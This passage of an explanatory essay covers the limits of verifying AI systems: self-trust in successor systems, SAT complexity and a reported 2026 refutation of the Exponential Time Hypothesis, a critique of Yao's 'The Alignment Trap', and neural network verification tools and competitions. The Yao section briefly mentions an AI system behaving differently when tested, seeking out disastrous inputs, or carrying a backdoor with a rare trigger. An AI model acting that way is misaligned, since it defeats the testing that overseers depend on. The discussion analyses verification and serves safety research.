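Another way around the problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. In set theory, for example, one can prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic lead only to true statements about whole numbers. But each generation then has to be weaker than the one before, the opposite of what people expect from a self-improving system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also studied constructions that count down from an unspecified number, which lets every generation follow the same written rule, although its trust still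 shrinks at each step.

Other proposals give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future probabilities without having to prove that they will be right. This is guaranteed only in the long run, so it doesn't show that the reasoner's trust is justified when it has to approve a successor.

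It may also be possible to make the successor safe whether or not the statements it proves are true. Suppose the successor controls a vehicle that has a separate speed limiter. The original system then only has to prove that the limiter works and that the successor can't tamper with it, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent either proof.

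## How fast does the cost of an answer grow?

Running a fixed neural network on every possible input would show whether it ever gives an unacceptable output, but a language model has far too many possible inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. Suppose every atom in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10²⁰ prompts a second. After 200 times the present age of the universe, they would have tested about 10¹²⁰ prompts, only enough to cover every prompt of 24 tokens.

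The question is decidable, so an algorithm for answering it exists. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that how fast the computation needed for an answer grows with the size of the question can matter as much as whether such an algorithm exists.

### What a thousand times more computing buys

If each added variable doubles the computation needed to solve a formula, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the computation instead grew with the square of the number of variables, the same computer could handle about 32 times as many.

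Better algorithms can slow the growth. In 3-SAT, a commonly studied version of SAT, each clause has at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps for *n* variables. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that needs about 1.618ⁿ steps. Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists later ones that need about 1.328ⁿ, or 1.307ⁿ if they can make random choices. The table shows how many variables each growth rate allows, ignoring smaller factors.

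| Growth in steps | Variables with 10¹⁸ steps | Variables with 10²¹ steps | Source of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 69 | Cook |
| 1.618ⁿ | 86 | 100 | Cook |
| 1.328ⁿ | 146 | 170 | Gaspers |
| 1.307ⁿ | 154 | 180 | Gaspers |

Switching from the first algorithm to the last helps far more than a thousandfold increase in computing would. But even the last is guaranteed to handle only 180 variables. The formula for the Pythagorean triples had thousands, and a solver finished it in two days. The growth rates describe the hardest formula of each size, and many formulas are much easier.

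### NP-completeness

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of someone at Facebook searching for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

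Problems like this belong to a class called NP because a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a program can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

Colouring a map with three colours, for example, can be translated into SAT this way. Each country gets three variables, one per colour. The clause "France is red or France is green or France is blue" gives France a colour, and "France is not red or Spain is not red" stops the two neighbours from both being red. With such clauses for every country, and for every border in each colour, any assignment that satisfies the formula gives a valid colouring. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore also colour maps quickly.

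Translations also exist in the other direction. They connect tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, so either all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. The P versus NP problem is whether they do, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

### Large easy formulas and small hard ones

NP-completeness is a property of a whole problem, so an engineer can't use it to predict how hard one particular formula will be. Solvers routinely handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables, yet a random formula with several hundred can be too hard for them.

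Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one reason structure helps. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, but they fall into two groups of 50 and no clause mentions variables from both. We can solve each group separately, trying at most 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰, which is over 500 trillion times fewer. In a random formula, many clauses will usually link the two groups, however we divide the variables.

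Formulas from engineering rarely split this neatly. But a chip's parts have limited connections between them, and guessing the values of a few important variables can force the values of thousands of others. Researchers still can't fully explain why solvers do so well on these formulas.

Even in pure mathematics, the number of variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) points out that formulas for factoring the large numbers used in encryption might be smaller than the Pythagorean formula, and asks why the Pythagorean formula should be any harder. It concludes that the pattern of the triples must have helped the solver, and leaves open whether factoring also has helpful patterns.

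### When the method is the limit

Some small formulas are hard in a way that better hardware can't fix. Suppose 11 pigeons have to fit into 10 holes, with at most one pigeon in each hole. This is obviously impossible. Written as a formula, the puzzle has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It has 11 clauses that require each pigeon to have a hole and 550 that forbid two pigeons from sharing one.

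The solvers described earlier guess, fail and learn a clause from the failure. Each learned clause follows from earlier ones by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses. For example, resolution combines "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or *c*" into "*b* or *c*". When such a solver shows that a formula has no solution, its run therefore contains a resolution proof about as long as the run itself.

In 1985 Armin Haken showed that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas is exponentially long. For large enough formulas, each added hole multiplies the minimum length by at least some fixed factor above 1. Cleverer guessing or faster processors can't avoid this, because no short resolution proof exists.

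Short proofs exist if the rules allow new variables. In 1976, Stephen Cook showed how new variables can reduce the puzzle with 11 pigeons and 10 holes to one with 10 pigeons and 9 holes, then to 9 and 8, and so on. A solver that can count also finishes quickly. The certificate format for the Pythagorean triples already allows some steps beyond resolution, but a solver still has to find the useful ones.

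### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The growth rate has fallen from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ, but there may be a limit to how far it can fall. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed one in 1999. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps in the worst case. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible growth rate approaches 2ⁿ as the maximum clause length increases.

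Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies produced Lean proofs, and within days other researchers posted simpler versions of the argument.

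Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. The exponent is at most a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a smaller factor. It grows with *n* but becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so no fixed *c* can work. The algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes SETH, and it can count the assignments that satisfy a formula.

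Dias and Lima illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. The rules share switch 2, so the puzzle doesn't split into separate parts.

The method adds a dial, *T*, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. At *T* = 0 the puzzle is the original one. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts, one with switches 1 and 2 and the other with switch 3. The first part has three good settings and the second has one, so there are 3 × 1 = 3 good settings in total.

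The count, extended to every position of the dial, is 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. Given its height of 3 at *T* = 1 and its slope of −2, we can follow the line back to *T* = 0 and get the answer, 5. For large formulas the line becomes a more complicated curve, and the algorithm needs several points where the formula splits, at least approximately. Most of the difficulty is in finding those points and the slopes with less computation than trying every assignment would take.

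### How large must a formula be?

The refutation concerns running time as formulas grow without limit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated running time still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

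Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports that both companies say their algorithms are not meant to be run. Anthropic notes that one of its bounds beats trying every assignment only when the number of clauses has thousands of digits. The result is purely asymptotic, meaning that it describes growth as the input size increases without limit.

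Majdoddin used Claude to look for improvements and, for general 3-SAT, lowered the estimated size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones from about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables to about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can gain anything below about 2 to the power of 6,000 variables, even with better constants, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea.

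Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the guess-and-learn method of today's solvers. The calculations support this for the algorithms published so far, but they can't rule out a new method. Fortnow also admits in the post to having given up predicting what AI will prove next.

### Which lower bounds lost their support?

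Computer scientists had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. One is computing the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the texts' length. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) explains that the case against a much faster algorithm rested on SETH, because such an algorithm would also have solved SAT faster than SETH allows.

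Because this argument works in only one direction, the new SAT algorithms don't provide a faster way to compare texts. The old bound may still be true, but it has lost its main support. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) makes the same point about finding a group of *k* mutual friends in a network, where *k* is small compared with the network. Nobody has turned the new algorithms into a much faster method for that problem either.

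Other bounds are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of people no two of whom know each other. This problem translates into 3-SAT efficiently enough to benefit from the new algorithms. If the group must also satisfy a condition such as being connected, the natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*, which cancels the gain. The new algorithms don't help with the travelling salesman problem either, because its translation adds too many variables.

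*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a hypothesis from 1990. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2 to the power of *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't come close to that speed. The paper shows that many of the old lower bounds survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. But it is still only a hypothesis, and researchers' confidence in ETH turned out to be misplaced.

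Two other standard assumptions were disproved in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the time from about *n*² to *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹². Ignoring constants, this halves the time once the list has 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

P versus NP remains open. ETH would have implied that P and NP are different, but its failure doesn't imply that they are equal, since the new running times are still far from polynomial. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm. A commenter on his post replied that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, whose proof had to rule out every arrangement of balls.

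AI has proved some lower bounds. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. But Chukhin notes that for circuits, a standard model of computation, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a constant times *n* gates, where *n* is the input size. One way to prove that P and NP differ would be to prove a far stronger bound of this kind.

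Settling whether P equals NP might change little in practice. If they are equal, the polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use. If they differ, solvers can still work well on the formulas people care about.

### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses computational complexity to argue that nobody can verify highly capable AI systems. Yao expects society to tolerate fewer failures as systems become more powerful, while checking for failures becomes harder. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI systems can do, accept risks they can't verify, or find a way to make systems safe without relying on verification.

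The central theorem uses a system built from a logical formula with *m* variables. The system reads *m* bits, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise, so it is always safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding this is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems whose counterexamples are quick to check. A polynomial-time verifier for all such systems would therefore prove that P equals NP.

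Yao assumes that safety means safety on every input, and argues that a capable system, or an attacker, may seek out the rare inputs that cause a disaster. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input. But the theorem is also about the worst case over all the systems someone might have to verify, and, as with Rice's theorem, developers need to verify only the system they want to use. Engineers can prove that a particular multiplication circuit is correct for every input, even though checking circuits in general is coNP-complete.

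The theorem also covers only extremely small failure rates. A system that fails on one of its 2*ᵐ* inputs has a failure rate of 2⁻*ᵐ*, so the proof works only when the permitted rate is below that. Yao gives one failure in a billion as a realistic requirement and says it falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that rate only for smaller systems, those with *m* below 30. A larger system with a single bad input still meets the requirement, so the construction no longer shows that checking it is hard.

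If the permitted failure rate is one in a billion, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system meets it, however complex the system is. This works only if the tests resemble actual use and the system doesn't behave differently when tested. Yao is right that an attacker who searches for bad inputs breaks the first condition, so random testing can't replace a guarantee for every input.

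ETH doesn't appear in any of Yao's theorems, and the coNP-completeness result doesn't depend on it. But Yao also says that verification "requires exponential time", which doesn't follow from coNP-completeness without a further assumption. For formulas with short clauses, the obvious candidate was ETH, which is now known to be false. Under the hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues favour, verification would still take nearly exponential time in the worst case, so the correction makes little practical difference.

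Another theorem, about hidden backdoors, assumes that certain pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, take exponential time to break. The new algorithms are not known to refute this assumption. But the theorem's example is weak because the system behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the problem only about one time in a million. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be a much better example.

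Yao also argues that safe systems are vanishingly rare among all possible ones. One version counts a single function as safe among all the functions a system could compute. By that count, correct multiplication is vanishingly rare too, yet engineers design chips that do it. Another version says that safe settings of a neural network's weights have measure zero, which roughly means that a random choice would never hit one. Yao overlooks that a network with some safety margin stays safe when its weights change slightly. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random systems met the chosen safety threshold.

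### What moves the limit in practice

More hardware helps most when a search is already nearly feasible. Thousands of processors could finish the search for five-colour Schur sums in days. If a search's running time doubles with every variable, the same processors would allow only about a dozen more variables in the same time.

A better algorithm can do much more, as the pigeonhole formulas show, but a better theoretical growth rate doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is useful in practice. The algorithms that refuted ETH have the best known growth rate for 3-SAT, yet they have no practical use. The guess-and-learn method solves enormous formulas despite its poor guarantees.

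Those formulas are solvable because of their structure, and people can sometimes build such structure into a system. Suppose the last step of a chatbot's software cuts off every reply at 500 words. Engineers can prove that no reply is longer without testing any of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, because the proof only has to cover that last step. What the reply says, however, depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts to improve performance, usually with no regard for how easy they are to check.

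## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Engineers can prove, without looking at a chatbot's weights, that its replies never exceed 500 words. To prove something about what the replies say, they have to reason about the weights, which is called neural network verification. A typical verification problem is to determine whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given set.

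Suppose a network labels photos by scoring each possible label and choosing the one with the highest score, and it correctly labels one photo as a stop sign. We may want to know whether it would still do so if every pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The inputs are then all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and the condition is that "stop sign" scores higher than every other label. This condition is linear because it only compares weighted sums of the outputs. A robustness property is a claim of this kind, that the answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one.

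Testing can cover only some of these images. A verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that breaks the condition (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

### ReLU units and the number of cases

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In verification research, this function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

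If we knew which units received a positive sum and which a negative one, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could check the condition quickly. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid most of these cases. They studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses data on the course and speed of its own aircraft and a nearby one to advise whether to turn. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

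Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

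They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. It is hard because any SAT formula can be turned into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause gives a network whose output is 0 exactly when an assignment satisfies the formula. (A few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A method that could quickly verify "the output is always at least 1" for every network could therefore solve SAT quickly.

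### Bounds and branching

Most verifiers now work with ranges of values. A tiny network shows how. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and it has two units and one output:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never above 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each value in turn. *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but this range is too wide to prove it. The calculation allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to be 1 at the same time, but *h*₁ is 1 only when *x* = 1, and *h*₂ is 1 only when *x* = −1.

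The verifier can now split the problem at *x* = 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. Together, the two halves prove the property.

This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds for a region, sets the region aside if they prove the property, and otherwise splits it and tries again. It also tests individual inputs for counterexamples. On a large network, the number of regions can grow exponentially, so good bounds are important.

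Interval arithmetic is fast, but its errors grow with every layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it for some steps of a more precise method. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers of 256 units, and by almost 800 with six layers. The bounds were still correct but far too loose to prove anything useful.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

The more precise method was CROWN, which keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It does this by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. In the tiny network, this gives

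- *h*₁ ≤ (1 + *x*)/2
- *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When we add the two lines, *x* cancels out, leaving *y* ≤ 1. CROWN therefore proves the property without any splitting.

In general, if a unit's sum *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). The lower line can be *αz* for any slope *α* between 0 and 1, and the choice affects what we can prove. Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never negative. With slope 1 for *h*₁ and slope 0 for *h*₂, we get only *y* ≥ *x*, and *x* could be as low as −1. If both slopes are equal, *x* cancels out again and we get *y* ≥ 0. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

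Even the best slopes sometimes give a loose bound. Between −1 and 1, the function ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best bound from such lines is 0.75. Splitting at *x* = 0.5 gives the exact maximum in both halves. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines adjustable slopes with branch-and-bound, and can calculate bounds for thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Another verifier, NeuralSAT, borrows clause learning from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive units is impossible, it records the combination and avoids searching it again.

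Memory limits the size of the networks these tools can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They divided the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. During branching, however, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

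### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 3,373 properties in the main track. The organizers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with one GPU.

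The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the properties, or 94%. It proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights per network | Time limit per property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
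| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become faster. On the ACAS Xu properties, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property.

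AI has also started to write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second with 3,108 solved properties, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

The 94% score may not carry over to other questions people might ask about networks, because the people who propose problem sets choose networks and time limits that suit current tools, and participants vote on which sets to include in the main track. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry that looks for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46% of the properties.

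The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left open 77 of 200 properties of transformers less than a thousandth of VGG16's size. The VGG16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When the allowed changes are small enough, most ReLU units stay on the same side of zero for all of them, so the verifier needs few splits. A program called Relusplitter creates harder tests by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can fall on either side of zero.

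The number of inputs matters too. One problem set contains networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five tools solved all of it.

### Wrong answers and rounding

The competition doesn't require tools to provide certificates for their proofs, as SAT solvers can. The organizers notice a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, they penalized NeuralSAT 94 times for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The winner received one penalty, on a problem set designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods.

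Some false proofs may escape notice. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while the next best tool reported proofs of 123. The people who created this set had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets, although it may simply have a better method for small vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues name certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, and researchers have begun to develop them.

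A mathematically correct proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs on a real computer. Verifiers usually model networks using real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, in a format called floating point. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In real arithmetic, the output always equals the input, so we can prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In the common 32-bit format, a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, so the output is 0.

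The order of the calculation also matters. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the input, it gets the right answer. Different GPUs and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) state in *Vertex-Softmax* that their guarantees hold for real arithmetic, but their experiments use ordinary floating point. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the true value between them but makes the bounds slightly looser. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

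The competition's organizers changed the rules for 2026 because of rounding problems. They had previously accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly exceeded the limits, so one tool could get credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. Now the input must stay exactly within its limits, and a fixed version of one software library calculates the output. If that output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software.

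Rounding matters little when a proof leaves a wide margin, for example when "stop sign" scores far above every other label. It matters more if someone deliberately searches for borderline inputs. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to reduce the computing resources a network needs. This creates a different network, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Transformers and frontier models

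Today's language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the photo classifiers above. A transformer combines information from different tokens in a step called attention. It gives every token a score, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. If one score rises, every other weight falls, so uncertainty about one token affects the whole average. To calculate the scores, the transformer also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, which makes accurate linear bounds harder to find.

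Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved part of this problem exactly. Suppose we know a range for the score of each of 16 tokens and want the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values. They proved that the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and that only 17 of these need checking. The average is lowest when tokens with low values get their highest possible scores and tokens with high values get their lowest, so the verifier only has to sort the tokens by value and try each cut-off point between the two groups.

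This helped a great deal on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. For one size of pixel change, the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of change, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Verification of language models is at a similar scale. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, say the verification of transformers is still at a very early stage. They tested their method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. They tried to prove that a model's classification doesn't change when the numbers representing certain words change slightly.

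Researchers have proved things only about parts of larger language models. They often study these models using simpler stand-ins for individual layers, because the stand-ins have units that are easier to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when a sentence is changed slightly. The work mainly uses GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights.

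They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. A proof about the whole of GPT-2 would require every possible output of one layer to fall within the region they had checked for the next. At layer 6, the checked region was about five times too small. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The robustness property is false in those cases, so even a better verifier couldn't prove it.

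Other partial results have similar limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify the behaviour of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 under tiny changes. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies how strongly selected parts of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, can react to small changes in their input. Its argument about the whole model depends on measured errors and an unproved assumption, and it does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs.

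Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, already had 175 billion weights. That is over 1,200 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. More GPUs would help with the memory this requires, but they wouldn't by themselves tighten the bounds. If uncertainty grows with every layer, even a verifier with unlimited memory may get bounds too loose to use, and then it has to split an enormous number of regions.

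### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. In certified training, they calculate bounds for a small region around each training example and adjust the weights until the bounds guarantee the right answer throughout that region. Singh (2025) describes how to use the same kind of analysis to guide training and to check the finished network.

Training a network this way lowers its accuracy. The table shows four networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way for the 2026 competition. They sort small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the second column gives the largest change to each value that the network should withstand. Certified accuracy is the share of all test photos that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

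| Network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks without this kind of training correctly classify well over 90% of these photos. Networks trained to protect against changes of up to 8 steps, which people would barely notice, correctly classify fewer than 58%.

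For changes of up to 2 steps, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. The lower figure may reflect a limit of the verifier rather than of the network. If every undecided photo were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. More computation could settle this, and Kaulen considers computation a major bottleneck. Training better networks is of limited use if nobody can prove their guarantees in a reasonable time.

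Designers can also simplify the network. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of one of the usual ones. These networks classify about 60% of the CIFAR-10 photos correctly.

Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the task. An aircraft adviser with five inputs can be a small network, so its designers may lose little by making it verifiable. A general-purpose chatbot competes on its performance across thousands of tasks, and nobody has shown that certified training can produce one.

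### What these properties leave out

Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need a property to prove. Robustness is popular partly because people can state it just by choosing an example, a distance and the correct answer. But it is a weak requirement, since a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust around every photo of a stop sign. A proof about the region around one photo also doesn't apply to a photo taken from a different angle.

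The ACAS Xu properties come closer to what people mean by safety, because each input is a physical quantity such as speed or direction. Engineers can describe "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of input values that covers every such situation, including ones nobody has tested. A language model's inputs are texts, and no simple range of numbers contains all requests for help with a crime and nothing else.

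The competition's safeNLP problems show how far researchers have got with language. One task is to recognize when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is to recognize medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then sorts these lists into two classes.

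To create each property, researchers took a sentence, generated many variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

These proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, which could place a new variation outside the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may never occur in practice. The small network only sorts questions, so even if it recognizes "Are you a robot?" in every possible wording, the chatbot can still answer "no".

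Proving that the chatbot answers honestly would require a condition on whole replies, for every conversation that might lead to them. That condition can't be a simple comparison of scores, because "This dose is safe" and "This dose is unsafe" differ by two letters, and which of them is true depends on the medicine and the patient.

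## What can be proved about the software around an AI system?

A language model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until ordinary programs use it. Some programs store the file and limit who can copy it. Others load it onto GPUs, do the arithmetic and return each reply to the user who asked. When the model works as an agent, other programs control which files it can open, which websites it can reach and which commands it can run.

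A model's weights are hard to reason about partly because nobody chose them one by one. The programs around them are easier to reason about because people (and now AI systems) write those programs in languages with exact rules for what each instruction does. For example, engineers could prove that a storage server sends the weights only to five listed machines, and the proof wouldn't depend on the values of the weights.

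### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The specification of a short program usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition is what must be true afterwards. Take a program that multiplies two whole numbers, *m* and *n*, by repeated addition:

```
r = 0
k = 0
while k < n:
    r = r + m
    k = k + 1
```

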